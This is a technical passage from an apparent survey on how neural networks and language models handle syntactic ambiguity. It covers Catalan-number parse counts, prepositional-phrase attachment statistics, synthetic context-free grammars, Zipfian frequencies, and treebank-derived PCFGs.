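Almost all of this evidence comes from grammars in which a complete string has a single correct tree, whereas a complete English sentence can have more than one. Some ambiguity in English is local, meaning that later words resolve it. In "She knew the answer was wrong", "the answer" could be the object of "knew" until "was" shows that it is the subject of a new clause. Other ambiguity is global, meaning that it remains at the end of the sentence. In "I saw the man with the telescope", the grammar lets either the man or the speaker have the telescope. Readers often overlook global ambiguity because the meanings of the words resolve it. For example, they take "I saw the man with the beard" to mean that the man had a beard, because people don't use beards to see. In other cases, only the surrounding text or the situation resolves the ambiguity.

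### How many parses a sentence can have

Church and Patil's *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity* (1982) gives the classic count of the readings a sentence can have. Its main example is the instruction "put the block in the box on the table". The block goes into the box if "on the table" describes the box, and onto the table if "in the box" describes the block. Adding "in the kitchen" raises the number of readings to five. The block goes into the box in two, into the kitchen in two, and onto the table in one. The two kitchen readings differ only in whether "on the table" describes the block or the box it is in, which hardly matters when carrying out the instruction.

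A fourth phrase gives 14 readings. With n prepositional phrases, the number is the nth Catalan number:

Cat(n) = C(2n, n) − C(2n, n−1)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The formula counts the ways to place n pairs of brackets so that they nest properly. It starts with C(2n, n), the number of possible orders of n opening and n closing brackets, and subtracts C(2n, n−1), the number of those orders that are not properly nested. For three phrases this gives 20 − 15 = 5.

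| Prepositional phrases | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses | 1 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 42 | 132 | 429 | 1,430 | 4,862 |

For long sentences, each extra phrase multiplies the number of parses by nearly four. The Catalan numbers also count the binary trees over a string, such as the 14 trees for five words. Church and Patil call these constructions "every way ambiguous" because every possible binary tree over the phrases is a parse. They list conjunctions, strings of nouns and stacked relative clauses as further examples.

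Church and Patil checked the formula with EQSP, an English parser they had helped build. On sentences such as "It was the number of products of products", EQSP found exactly the predicted number of parses for up to nine phrases. Ambiguous words add more parses. In "to total with products near profits", "total" can be a noun, which gives three prepositional phrases and five parses, or a verb, which gives two phrases and two parses. EQSP found all seven, and 19 when the sentence had one more phrase. These test sentences are artificial, but Church and Patil also report that, in their experience with EQSP, some very natural sentences may have hundreds or even thousands of parses.

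They suggest that a parser should not build the trees for such constructions. It could instead count the phrases and look up the ready-made set of trees in a table, since the grammar rules none of them out. For the same reason, the grammar doesn't help choose among them.

### Choosing by the words

A plain PCFG ranks some parses above others, but the ranking cannot depend on which words are involved. In the toy grammar from the first section, the two attachments of a "with" phrase differ in only one rule, so the odds are always 4 to 3 in favour of the noun. This works well enough for "astronomers saw stars with ears", but "astronomers saw stars with telescopes" gets the same odds, even though the astronomers are the ones with the telescopes.

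Hindle and Rooth (1993), in *Structural Ambiguity and Lexical Relations*, measured how far the words alone can determine where a prepositional phrase attaches. They ran an automatic parser over 13 million words of Associated Press news stories from 1989 and tabulated which prepositions followed which verbs and nouns. Some cases are unambiguous. In "spare it from", for example, the phrase must attach to the verb because a prepositional phrase cannot modify a pronoun. They used the table to estimate how strongly each preposition is associated with a given verb and a given noun, then chose the attachment with the stronger association. A later paper, *Attaching Multiple Prepositional Phrases*, reports 80% accuracy for the method.

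Raw word counts can favor the wrong attachment. McCallum (2004), in lecture slides on the method, uses the sentence "Chrysler confirmed that it would end its troubled venture with Maserati". In his counts, "with" follows "end" 607 times out of 5,156 (11.8%) and "venture" 155 times out of 1,442 (10.7%). The higher rate attaches "with Maserati" to "end", but it belongs with "venture". McCallum corrects this with structural information, by adding a general preference for the nearer attachment site.

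The method also ignores the noun inside the phrase, so it treats "saw the man with the telescope" and "saw the man with the beard" the same way, yet it is right about four times out of five. In an earlier paper with the same title, from 1991, Hindle and Rooth conclude that word statistics can solve parsing problems that seem to require complex reasoning. A language model learns similar but much richer associations by learning to predict words, so for attachment, too, it may be able to predict natural text well with less computation than parsing would take.

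### Grammars chosen to have one parse

Allen-Zhu and Li built three more families of grammars, called cfg8, cfg9 and cfg0, in which a rule may replace a symbol with a single other symbol. The resulting trees are lopsided, with some tokens effectively closer to the root than others. Single-symbol rules also tend to create global ambiguity, because there can be more ways to derive the same tokens from the root.

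| Family | Levels | Symbols produced by a rule | Several parses per string? | Probed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cfg3 | 7 | 2 or 3 | Hardly ever | Yes |
| cfg8 | 7 | 1, 2 or 3 | Often | No |
| cfg9 | 7 | 1, 2 or 3, but only one symbol per level may have a single-symbol rule | Hardly ever | Yes |
| cfg0 | 11 | 1 or 2 | Often | No |

Most tokens in a cfg8 string have more than one possible set of ancestors, so Allen-Zhu and Li call linear probing on cfg8 "not meaningful". They leave out cfg0 for the same reason. To avoid the problem in cfg9, they drew a grammar at random, generated a few strings from it, and used a dynamic program to check that each had only one parse. If any string had more than one, they discarded the grammar and drew another.

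Networks the size of GPT-2 small learned all three families almost perfectly, especially with relative or rotary attention. On cfg9, probes could again recover the tree from the activations. So the structure can be decoded, and is stored at span ends, even when the trees are not perfectly even. There is no probing evidence either way for globally ambiguous strings.

For such strings, a probe could predict the probability of each candidate phrase given the whole string, instead of a single correct symbol. The inside-outside algorithm computes these probabilities. In the toy grammar, for example, the noun phrase "stars with ears" has a probability of four sevenths. If the probe succeeded, that would suggest that the network represents several readings and roughly how likely each one is.

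The completion test can't show whether a network represents an ambiguity, because the dynamic program that marks a completion checks only that the string has at least one parse. "Astronomers saw stars with ears" passes whether the network represents one reading, both or neither. Comparing the network's next-token probabilities with the true ones is a stricter test, but the true probabilities are sums over all the parses, so a network might match them without telling the parses apart. Also, the tree behind a finished string doesn't affect later text from a PCFG, whereas in English the intended reading often affects what comes next. For example, the next sentence may mention who put the telescope away.

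### Turning the ambiguity up

Parley's grammars, which have an adjustable parameter f, come from *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, February 2026). Each level has v symbols. Each symbol can become any of fv pairs or fv² triples, drawn at random from those not assigned to another symbol. Each pair or triple therefore has at most one parent, so ambiguity arises only because phrases vary in length. For example, the sequence a b c may be a triple, or the pair a b followed by the start of another phrase.

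We can roughly estimate how global ambiguity depends on f. For strings of typical length, each additional branching point about doubles the number of possible tree shapes and multiplies the chance that a wrong shape obeys the rules by f. The expected number of accidental parses of a string with N branching points is therefore roughly (2f)^N, which grows with N when f is above 1/2 and shrinks when f is below it. For ten branching points, it is about 0.001 at f = 1/4 and about 110 at f = 0.8. Parley and colleagues caution that this estimate leaves out wrong parses that reuse parts of the correct tree. Parley computed global ambiguity numerically and found it negligible up to about f = 3/8.

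The February experiments trained networks to predict the root symbol of a complete string, using strings labelled with the correct root. Unlike a completion test, this task depends on the choice between parses, because different parses usually lead to different roots. On highly ambiguous grammars, with f at 0.6 and 0.8, the networks' loss fell to the lowest possible value, which is above zero because the string leaves the root uncertain. The networks had learned to divide their probability correctly among the possible roots. An English reader can usually be more certain of the right parse, because the words favour one reading much more strongly.

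These were convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring positions in windows of fixed size, and the highly ambiguous grammars had only two levels. Parley and colleagues tested transformers only at f = 1/v, where there is very little ambiguity. Their results therefore do not show how a transformer handles global ambiguity.

They also measured how much training data the networks needed. The amount grew as v² with f = 1/v, and as v⁵ with f = 1/4 and three levels. Ambiguity may not be the only reason for the faster growth, because raising f also adds rules, and a network would need more data to learn these even if no string were ambiguous.

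### Fixed and varying trees

In November 2026, Parley examined how varying tree shapes affect the computation inside a transformer. The grammar had three levels of rules, eight symbols per level and f = 1/4, so each symbol could become any of 2 pairs or 16 triples. One set of GPT-2-style networks trained on strings in which every symbol became a triple, so the tree always had the same shape. Another set trained on strings in which pairs and triples were equally likely, which allows 1,872 tree shapes and string lengths from 8 to 27 tokens. Both sets had to predict only the last token of a string.

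The test used all-triple strings for both sets of networks. In the varied training data, this shape comes up about once in 8,192 strings, so good performance could not come from having seen it often. The loss of the networks trained on varying trees fell in stages, and Parley's formulas give the approximate level of each one:

| Stage | What the network can use | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | The previous two tokens, without knowing whether the last phrase is a pair or a triple | 1.21 |
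| 1b | The previous two tokens, knowing that the last phrase is a triple | 0.69 |
| 2 | The two levels of rules nearest the tokens | 0.35 |
| 3 | All three levels | 0.26 |

The gap between the top two rows is the cost of not knowing the shape of the tree. If the last phrase is a triple, the two tokens before the missing one leave about vf = 2 candidates for it, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If the last phrase is a pair, the single token before the missing one also leaves about two candidates, though usually different ones. A network that cannot tell which case it faces has to spread its probability over both sets, which adds another ln 2. About a fraction f of the candidates belong to both sets, and this overlap reduces the loss by f ln 2. The excess is therefore

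(1 − f) ln 2 = 0.75 × 0.693 ≈ 0.52 nats.

The networks' loss leveled off close to the predicted value. To get from stage 1a to stage 1b, a network needs evidence that the string ends in a genuine triple. If the three tokens before it also form a grammatical triple, the final one is unlikely to be an accident. Parley's probes support this explanation. At stage 1b, they could decode the symbol above those three earlier tokens, but not yet the symbol above the three before them.

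At f = 1/4 the ambiguity is only local, so anyone who knows all the rules can work out the correct tree. The lowest possible loss is therefore practically the same for fixed and varying trees. Networks trained on either kind reached it, but by different computations. With fixed trees, a network needed only as many layers as the grammar has levels. A probe at the last position could predict the missing token as well as one level of rules allows after the first layer, two levels after the second, and all three after the third.

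Networks trained on varying trees used their layers differently. In networks of six and twelve layers, the symbol nearest the root became fully readable only around the middle layer. Predictions of the last token then improved gradually through the second half of the layers. Parley interprets the first half as an inside pass, which builds phrases up from the tokens, and the second half as an outside pass, which uses the whole tree to correct the prediction. Three-layer networks never reached the final stage on varying trees, even with wider vectors and about ten million training steps. Six layers were enough, and twelve did no better.

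This is direct evidence that a property of the data can change the mechanism a network learns. A finding such as "one tree level per layer" may hold only when every tree has the same shape, and the trees of natural sentences vary in shape. The evidence for the inside and outside passes is weaker. Parley probed for the correct symbols and the final answer, but did not look for the rejected candidates that an inside pass also produces, or change activations to see whether the predictions changed accordingly.

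The experiment is also very different from English. The trees had three levels, the rules within each type were equally likely, and the networks learned to predict a single token per string. The tokens had no meaning and the ambiguity was purely local, so the rules were enough to determine a single valid parse for each string.

### The theoretical cost of ambiguity

Complexity theory can also help us study whether ambiguity makes parsing harder for a transformer. Jerad and colleagues add blank tokens to give the transformer space for intermediate results. For an input of length N, they add N⁶ blank tokens for an arbitrary context-free language and N³ for an unambiguous one.

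The larger number comes from parsing in parallel. To finish in a number of steps that grows only with log N, the algorithm cuts the tree near its middle, which produces phrases with a gap, such as a sentence missing one noun phrase. The phrase and the gap each have two ends, so there are about N⁴ possibilities. Each can be cut again at any of about N² inner phrases, so trying all the cuts at once takes about N⁶ places. In an unambiguous language, at most one chain of steps connects any two table entries, so the algorithm can follow these chains without storing every alternative. It then needs about N³ places, and the number of steps grows with the square of log N. Ignoring constant factors, a 20-word sentence takes 64 million places in the general case and 8,000 if the language is unambiguous.

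These figures are upper bounds, so a cleverer construction might need less space. They also have to cover the worst grammar and the worst string at every length, which makes them a poor guide to the space needed for an average English sentence. A network might parse average sentences with a method that fails on rare or very long ones. The existence of a construction doesn't show that training would find it. When Jerad and colleagues trained transformers with extra loops and padding, accuracy rose by up to eight percentage points, but all of their test languages were unambiguous.

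The bounds also concern recognition, which means deciding whether a string is grammatical. Choosing a reading is a separate problem, as one of Church and Patil's examples shows. Under the rules NP → John and NP → NP and NP, "John and John and John and John" has five parses, but recognising such strings is trivial because it only requires checking that "John" and "and" alternate. Replacing the second rule with NP → John and NP produces exactly the same strings with one parse each, so the language counts as unambiguous for Jerad and colleagues. The new grammar loses the different groupings, which don't matter for recognition. They do matter for meaning, since the grouping in "the block in the box on the table" determines where the block ends up.

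### Garden paths and attachment in language models

Pretrained language models do learn what words mean, at least in the sense of which words go together. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied how such models handle garden-path sentences, which seem to have one structure and turn out to have another. For example, "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, which makes the bill the thing signed, or with "was", which makes it the subject of a new clause. The corresponding continuations of "The guitarist knew the song" are a full stop and "was".

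Hanna and Mueller used 72 sentences of three types and mainly one small model, Pythia-70m, with about 70 million parameters. They compared the probabilities it gave to the two continuations, then changed the verb. "Rejected" requires an object, whereas "arrived" cannot take one. The model's probabilities moved in the right direction each time, so it was using information about whether individual verbs take objects, which a grammar with a single symbol for all verbs cannot record. With "arrived", however, it only came close to giving the two continuations equal probability. Hanna and Mueller suggest that this is partly because writers normally put a comma after such a verb, and the model did give the correct reading a higher probability when the researchers added one.

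Hanna and Mueller used sparse autoencoders to find out what produced these preferences. Menon and colleagues had used the same method on grammar-trained networks and found features that often made no difference to the output. Hanna and Mueller instead selected features by their estimated effect on the two probabilities, then turned selected features up or down and confirmed that this changed the preferred reading. Many of the important features in later layers were syntactic. One was active at the ends of subordinate clauses and another at the subjects of embedded clauses. Others reflected shortcuts unrelated to syntax, and many in the early layers detected particular words, such as "the".

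Most of the active features supported one reading, but some supported the other at the same time. This resembles a parsing table that still holds candidates that later words may rule out, which the probes on cfg3 did not look for. The resemblance is loose, because a next-token model must give some probability to both continuations anyway and can do so without representing two trees. When Hanna and Mueller asked the models follow-up questions about the sentences, the models did not reuse the features that had guided their predictions. The features that help a model predict well may therefore play no part when it answers questions about what a sentence meant.

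The features also explain only part of the model's behaviour. Hanna and Mueller score each set of features by how well it reproduces the whole model's preference, where 1 is a perfect match. The 65 features for the "signed" type scored 3.48, and the 155 for the "knew" type scored 0.20. A good match would take many hundreds of features.

A garden-path sentence has only one structure by the time it ends, so these results concern local ambiguity. There is less evidence about global ambiguity in natural text. Jerad and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liu and others as evidence that transformers struggle with syntactically ambiguous sentences, but the language models of 2023 are long out of date. *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models* (2025) notes that nobody had specifically analysed how language models choose between kinds of prepositional phrase, and studies this in Google's Gemma-2.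 The model has to continue a sentence with a phrase beginning with "with", in a context where it could plausibly describe either the noun or the action. Each possible continuation is unambiguous, so the output shows which attachment the model preferred. This tests how a model chooses what to write, whereas a model reading "I saw the man with the telescope" is given the phrase and can keep predicting words without settling who had the telescope.

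## Skewed word and rule frequencies

Most English words are rare, and a model can use a word to decide where a phrase attaches only if it has seen that word often enough to learn how it behaves. Allen-Zhu and Li's hard grammars, by contrast, have only three tokens, every rule has a probability of at least one in four, and each token and rule appears millions of times during training.

### Zipf's law

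Zipf's law is a rough description of how often words occur. If r is a word's rank in a list that runs from the most frequent word to the least frequent, its frequency is about C / r^α, where C and α are constants and α is usually near 1. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot added a third constant, β:

f(r) = C / (r + β)^α

The correction matters mainly for the commonest words, because adding a small β to a rank in the thousands changes almost nothing.

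*Distributions in text* (Baroni, 2006) gives word counts for the Brown corpus, about a million words of American English. In the table below, α is 1 and C is chosen so that both formulas are exact for "the". Setting β to 0.35 makes the corrected formula nearly exact for "of" as well.

| Rank | Word | Actual count | Zipf's law | With Mandelbrot's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | 62,642 | 62,642 | 62,642 |
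| 2 | of | 35,971 | 31,321 | 35,986 |
| 3 | and | 27,831 | 20,881 | 25,244 |
| 10 | for | 8,811 | 6,264 | 8,171 |

The ten most common words make up 23% of the corpus (232,425 of 996,883 tokens). For a vocabulary of this size, the simple law predicts 26% and the corrected one 23%. Of the 53,076 different words in the corpus, 24,374 (46%) occur only once, and together they make up only 2.4% of the tokens. Collecting more text doesn't get rid of such words. The written part of the British National Corpus has over 86 million tokens, and 46% of its different words still occur only once. Word sequences are even more skewed, with 92% of the different three-word sequences in the Brown corpus occurring only once.

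The constants vary with the language and the kind of text. *Adaptive Communication*, a comparison of word forms across languages, fits an α of 1.2 to Fijian and 0.76 to Hungarian, with English and German in between. *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* reports an average of 1.38 across languages for speech addressed to children. Inflection alone does not explain the skew, since Corral, Boleda and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2015), in *Zipf’s Law for Word Frequencies*, still found a power law when they counted all forms of a word together.

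### Skewed words and skewed rules

A grammar can produce very unequal word frequencies even if it uses all the rules for a symbol equally often. In the toy grammar from the first section, P → with is the only rule for prepositions, so it isn't favoured over any other, but "with" still makes up about 39% of the words generated. It is common because every noun after the first two needs a "with". The same effect probably explains much of the frequency of English function words such as "the" and "of". Rule skew is a separate property, in which a symbol rewrites in a few ways most of the time and in many other ways occasionally.

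The frequencies of grammar rules in English also seem to be skewed, though the evidence is less detailed than for words. When Allen-Zhu and Li derived a grammar from the Penn Treebank, they dropped every rule that occurred fewer than 50 times. They describe the dropped rules as a large set, each with a probability of at most 0.2%. The symbol for noun phrases still had 65 rules. The rules therefore have a long tail, but these figures do not establish that their frequencies follow Zipf's law.

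The number of rules per symbol matters as much as how evenly probability is spread among them. If the 65 noun-phrase rules followed Zipf's law with α = 1, the most common would have a probability of 21% and the rarest 0.3%. No symbol in cfg3f has more than four rules, and under the same law the most common of four would have a probability of 48% and the rarest 12%. Unequal probabilities alone would therefore not give the cfg3 grammars a tail close to that of a natural grammar.

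Allen-Zhu and Li left out rare rules, which take a larger network and longer training to learn. Rare rules also make a failed probe hard to interpret, because the network may not store phrase types in a readable form, or it may never have learned the rule that produced the phrase. The researchers could mostly ignore the second explanation with cfg3, but it is a serious possibility for a language model whenever the construction is uncommon.

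### Grammars with bags of words

Allen-Zhu and Li tested a larger vocabulary using cfg3i, a grammar in which every nonterminal has two rules. They gave each of its three terminal symbols a bag of tokens, generated strings of terminals, and replaced each terminal with a token drawn independently from its bag. They call this an implicit CFG because the training text contains the tokens and not the terminals. The bags are analogous to word classes such as nouns and verbs.

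The grammar came in eight versions, one for each combination of vocabulary size (90 or 300 tokens), bag type (disjoint or overlapping), and token probabilities within a bag (equal or unequal). The table shows what percentage of the time each network completed a 50-token prefix grammatically. In the "distance only" network, attention depends on the distance between tokens, not on what they are.

| Bags | Vocabulary | Within a bag | GPT, absolute | GPT, relative | GPT, rotary | Distance only |
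|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | 90 | Uniform | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.4 |
| Disjoint | 90 | Non-uniform | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 99.2 |
| Disjoint | 300 | Uniform | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Disjoint | 300 | Non-uniform | 98.1 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 96.4 |
| Overlapping | 90 | Uniform | 70.4 | 97.9 | 95.9 | 91.3 |
| Overlapping | 90 | Non-uniform | 75.4 | 91.9 | 87.8 | 83.6 |
| Overlapping | 300 | Uniform | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
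| Overlapping | 300 | Non-uniform | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.7 |

Unequal frequencies did little harm when the bags were disjoint. Overlap did much more harm with 90 tokens, especially for the original GPT. Allen-Zhu and Li write that adding bags of words does not make a grammar harder to learn, but their results support this only for disjoint bags. The perfect scores for overlapping bags with 300 tokens are hard to interpret. The test accepts a string if any assignment of its tokens to terminals makes it grammatical, so it gets easier to pass when more tokens belong to several bags.

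The trained networks stored the word classes in their embeddings, the vectors that a network assigns to tokens before it uses any context. Tokens from the same bag had similar embeddings, and when bags overlapped, tokens that belonged to the same combination of bags formed a group. The network could therefore look up a token's possible classes instead of working them out from the sentence each time.

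### A vocabulary of natural size

These embeddings were easy to learn. The vocabulary had 300 tokens and the training text had 4.9 billion, so each token appeared about 16 million times on average. There were only three classes, and the tokens in a bag were interchangeable, so there was nothing for an embedding to encode except class and frequency. An English vocabulary, by contrast, has tens of thousands of words. Many are rare, many belong to several classes, and each has a meaning that also affects which words appear near it.

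*Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori et al., 2024) provides evidence from natural text. The study probed BERT at different points in its training for whether a word was a noun or an adjective in sentences such as "The dog is happy". A probe on the embeddings can use only the word itself, whereas a probe on the seventh layer can also use the rest of the sentence. Early in training, the seventh-layer probe did clearly better. This advantage shrank as training went on, and did so faster for the 1,500 most frequent nouns and adjectives than for the 1,500 least frequent. In natural text, too, information about word class moves into the embeddings during training, and it does so faster for frequent words.

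Anand and colleagues also tested sentences such as "The happy is dog", which has an adjective in a noun's position and a noun in an adjective's. Early in training, BERT classified these words by position, but later it relied increasingly on the words themselves. They then replaced both words with random vectors, which is like using made-up words, as in "The gluck is wug". The probe did well on these early in training but fell to chance by the end, so the trained network could no longer infer an unfamiliar token's class from its place in the sentence.

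The embedding result should therefore hold for common words that nearly always belong to one class, but only in part for words of several classes. The embedding of "saw" is the same in every sentence, so it can encode that the word may be a noun or a verb, but later layers have to determine which it is. Language models usually split rare words into pieces that also occur in other words, so no single embedding belongs to the whole word, and the network has to determine its class from several tokens. Anand and colleagues tested only nouns and adjectives, and only words that belong to one class at least 80% of the time, so their results do not show how well BERT handles the harder cases.

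### Learning when some rules are rare

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, worked out how skewed rule frequencies affect the amount of data a network needs. Their grammars are a simpler version of Parley's, with L levels of rules, v symbols per level and m rules per symbol. Every rule produces s symbols, so all the trees have the same shape. No two symbols produce the same sequence, so there is no ambiguity. At one level, the kth most frequent rule for a symbol has probability f_k proportional to k^−(1+a), which is Zipf's law with an exponent of 1 + a. At all other levels, the rules are equally likely.

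In one task, convolutional networks had to name the root symbol of a complete string. If all the rules are equally likely, the networks need about v·m^L training strings. With far fewer they do no better than guessing, and with more they learn all the rules at about the same point, so the error follows a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve. With Zipfian rules, the error eventually falls as a power of the number of training strings P:

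error ∝ P^(−a/(1+a))

The exponent follows from a short argument. A network can work out which sequences come from the same symbol, because these sequences occur with the same roots. Suppose that it learns a rule once it has enough examples to detect this pattern above the random noise in the data. The amount of data required is inversely proportional to the rule's probability:

P_k ≈ v·m^(L−1) / f_k

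Since f_k falls as k^−(1+a), a network trained on P strings has learned the rules up to a rank k(P) that grows as P^(1/(1+a)). The total probability of the rules it has not learned is the sum of f_k over all higher ranks, which is roughly proportional to k(P)^−a. This total therefore falls roughly as P^(−a/(1+a)).

For a = 1, 100 times as much data lets the network learn ten times as many rules, and the chance that a given position involves an unlearned rule falls to a tenth of its previous value. When the skew is at the bottom level, a string has s^(L−1) such positions, and a mistake at any of them can make the answer wrong. Having more positions multiplies the error but doesn't change the exponent of the power law. The power law ends when the network has learned all m rules.

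The experiments closely matched this calculation for several values of a and m, and the curves had a similar shape whether the skew was at the top or the bottom level. The same exponent occurs in simple models of memorisation, in which a learner is correct on exactly the items it has already seen. These networks gradually accumulated rules. They could not have been memorising whole strings, because any particular string is extremely unlikely to occur twice.

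Next-token prediction gave a different result. Transformers reduced to their attention layers were trained to predict the last token of each string. Even with equally likely rules, they learned in steps, each adding one more level of the tree. Each further level requires about m² times as much data, because tokens further apart in the tree are more weakly correlated. It also divides the excess loss, the amount above the eventual minimum, by about v^(s−1)/m. In the main experiment, v was 32, m was 8 and s was 2, so each step took 64 times as much data and cut the excess loss to a quarter. Over many steps, the excess loss therefore follows a power law, P^(−1/3), where P is the amount of data, since the cube root of 64 is 4.

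Making the bottom-level rules Zipfian changes the data required for each rule, which is again proportional to 1/f_k. But the data required still grows by a factor of m² from one level to the next, and each level still reduces the excess loss by the same factor, so the asymptotic decay is unchanged. In transformers trained with several values of a, skew changed the details of the curve and the final loss but not the rate of the long decline, even in the extreme case where each bottom-level symbol had only one possible rule. Learning to use more distant context is the slow part of next-token prediction, and rare bottom-level rules have little effect on it.

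This is mildly reassuring for arguments from synthetic to natural language, because researchers who choose rules uniformly may still correctly describe the large-scale pattern of how next-token prediction improves with data. However, the calculation covers only fixed trees with skew at one level. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the same conclusion with skew at every level but did not test it.

### Blurred stages

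Skew affects the finding that networks learn a tree from the leaves upwards in distinct stages. In the first stage of next-token prediction, a network memorises which short sequences are possible, starting with the most frequent. Cagnetta and colleagues isolated this stage with a one-level grammar with 128 symbols and 32 rules per symbol. When the rules are equally likely, a network needs about 4,000 examples to start learning the sequences, and the loss then drops sharply. With Zipfian rule frequencies and a = 1, it begins to learn the most common sequences after a little more than 100 examples but needs on the order of 100,000 for the rarest, so the loss falls gradually.

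The formulas also imply that neighbouring stages overlap when a is greater than 1. Learning a symbol's rarest rule takes m^(1+a) times as much data as learning its most common one, while moving up one level takes m² times as much. At a = 1 these factors are equal, so the network is still learning the rarest rules at one stage when the most common rules at the next become useful. If rule frequencies had an exponent near 1, as word frequencies do, a would be close to 0 and the stages would remain somewhat separate, although skew at several levels would presumably reduce the separation.

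A simulation of verb learning in *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) gave a similar result. A learner that stores individual examples took longer to show the patterns specific to each verb when verb frequencies were Zipfian, because rare verbs needed a disproportionate amount of text. In a language model, a common clause type could similarly become readable before a rare kind of noun phrase, even though the clause is higher in the tree. A fair test of leaves-first learning in natural text would compare constructions of similar frequency.

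### Memorising and using the context

If a phrase is frequent enough, a network can memorise it whole instead of working out its structure. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) examines these two strategies in a simpler setting. The experimenters trained networks on 100 orderings of the same items, each with its own cue, and varied how unequal the frequencies of the orderings were. With more skew, the networks did better on the orderings stored in their weights and worse on new ones they had to infer from context. They did well on both over a wide range of skews.

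A language model may likewise store common phrases and analyse uncommon ones. Storing phrases lets it make some predictions with less computation, which weakens the fourth premise of the argument from synthetic to natural language. Storage cannot replace analysis altogether, because most word sequences are too rare to memorise. The cfg3 grammars also have frequent short sequences, but these are so ambiguous that memorising them does not reveal the tree.

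Rare items also encourage networks to use their context. In-context learning is the ability to learn something new from the input without any change to the network's weights. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) linked this ability to the statistics of the training data. The researchers gave transformers eight pairs of handwritten characters and labels, then another character to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either memorise the labels or copy them from earlier in the sequence. To test copying, the researchers used new characters with arbitrary labels.

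The transformers learned to copy only when the data had many rare characters and characters tended to recur within a sequence, as words do within a text. They copied but did not memorise when all characters were equally frequent. They memorised the common characters but no longer copied when the frequencies were very skewed. They did both at a Zipf exponent of 1, which is close to that of natural language. They did not memorise the rare characters at any exponent.

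Later work has made this result look less stable. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports that in-context learning can fade if training continues long enough. Moderate skew delays this fading, but with a skew exponent of 2 the ability never appears. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025) finds that training data with a heavy tail of rare cases helps a model identify the right task when conditions change, but makes it generalise less well, especially when data are scarce.

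Anand and colleagues connect these results to syntax with an artificial task in which a network had to classify words as nouns or adjectives. The task had 10,000 words, 10% of which could be either. With skewed frequencies, the network tended to rely on memory for common words and on the sentence for rare ones. When the exponent reached 1.5, it eventually stopped using the sentence even for rare words. With no ambiguous words, it never learned to use the sentence. Training on natural language therefore encourages a model to use sentence structure in ways that training on three unambiguous tokens does not, especially for rare and ambiguous words.

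## Grammars extracted from real sentences

A grammar counted from real sentences has skewed frequencies and rare rules without anyone designing them in. It is still context-free, which makes it a useful test case between cfg3 and English. Researchers list every rule that the trees in a treebank use and estimate its probability by counting:

P(A → γ) = C(A → γ) / C(A)

Here γ is any sequence of symbols, C(A → γ) is how often the rule occurs, and C(A) is how often any rule rewrites A. In *PCFG Models of Linguistic Tree Representations*, Johnson (1998) obtained 14,962 rules this way from Wall Street Journal articles in the Penn Treebank. Johnson removed the words first, so the terminals were part-of-speech tags, such as "singular noun".

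### The independence assumption

Every PCFG assumes that the inside of a phrase depends on its surroundings only through its label. For a phrase labelled A,

P(inside | A, outside) = P(inside | A)

where "inside" means the words and the tree below A, and "outside" means the rest of the sentence and its tree. The inside-outside algorithm relies on this when it multiplies α(i, A, j) by β(i, A, j). In text generated from a PCFG, the assumption is true by construction. In English it often fails.

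The standard example is that pronouns are more common as subjects than as objects. *Accurate Unlexicalized Parsing* (Klein and Manning, 2003) reports that in the Penn Treebank, a subject is 8.7 times as likely as an object to be just a pronoun.

The assumption also fails for noun phrases inside other noun phrases. In Johnson's grammar, NP → NP PP has a probability of 0.112 and NP → NP PP PP has 0.006. The treebank's annotators normally use the second rule when two prepositional phrases modify a noun. But the grammar can also apply the first rule twice, with a probability of 0.112² ≈ 0.0125, because it treats the inner noun phrase like any other. The most probable parse therefore never uses the second rule. Johnson found 1,327 rules, almost 9% of the grammar, that are never used in the most probable parse because combinations of shorter rules are more probable.

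Johnson works through a simplified case to show how large the error can be. Suppose that a treebank contains only verb phrases like "saw the man with the telescope". In a fraction f of them, the prepositional phrase modifies the noun, and the tree uses VP → V NP and NP → NP PP. In the rest it modifies the verb, and the tree uses VP → V NP PP. Every tree also contains two simple noun phrases, each a determiner and a noun. Counting the rules gives NP → NP PP a probability of f/(2+f) and NP → Det N a probability of 2/(2+f). The two trees then have the probabilities

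noun attachment: f · f/(2+f) · [2/(2+f)]²

verb attachment: (1−f) · [2/(2+f)]²

and noun attachment's share of the total is f²/(2−f). In the real treebank f is about 0.48, with 7,033 noun attachments and 7,717 verb attachments. The formula turns this into 0.15. In the simplified treebank, an object that follows VP → V NP always contains a prepositional phrase, but the grammar gives this a probability of only 0.19, the average for all noun phrases.

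### Repairing the grammar

Johnson's fix, parent annotation, adds the parent node's label to each symbol. A subject becomes NP^S and an object NP^VP, so each has its own rules and probabilities. In the simplified case, this raises the share of noun attachment from 0.15 to f²/(f² + (1−f)²) = 0.46, close to the correct share, f = 0.48.

Johnson then parsed 1,578 new sentences using their correct tags. Parent annotation raised precision (the share of the parser's phrases that are correct) from 73.5% to 80.0% and recall (the share of the correct phrases that the parser finds) from 69.7% to 79.2%. It also increased the number of rules to 22,773, so many more probabilities had to be estimated from the data. Prepositional phrases may have contributed little to the gain. Separating the S at the top of a sentence from embedded ones alone improved the average of the two scores by about 3%.

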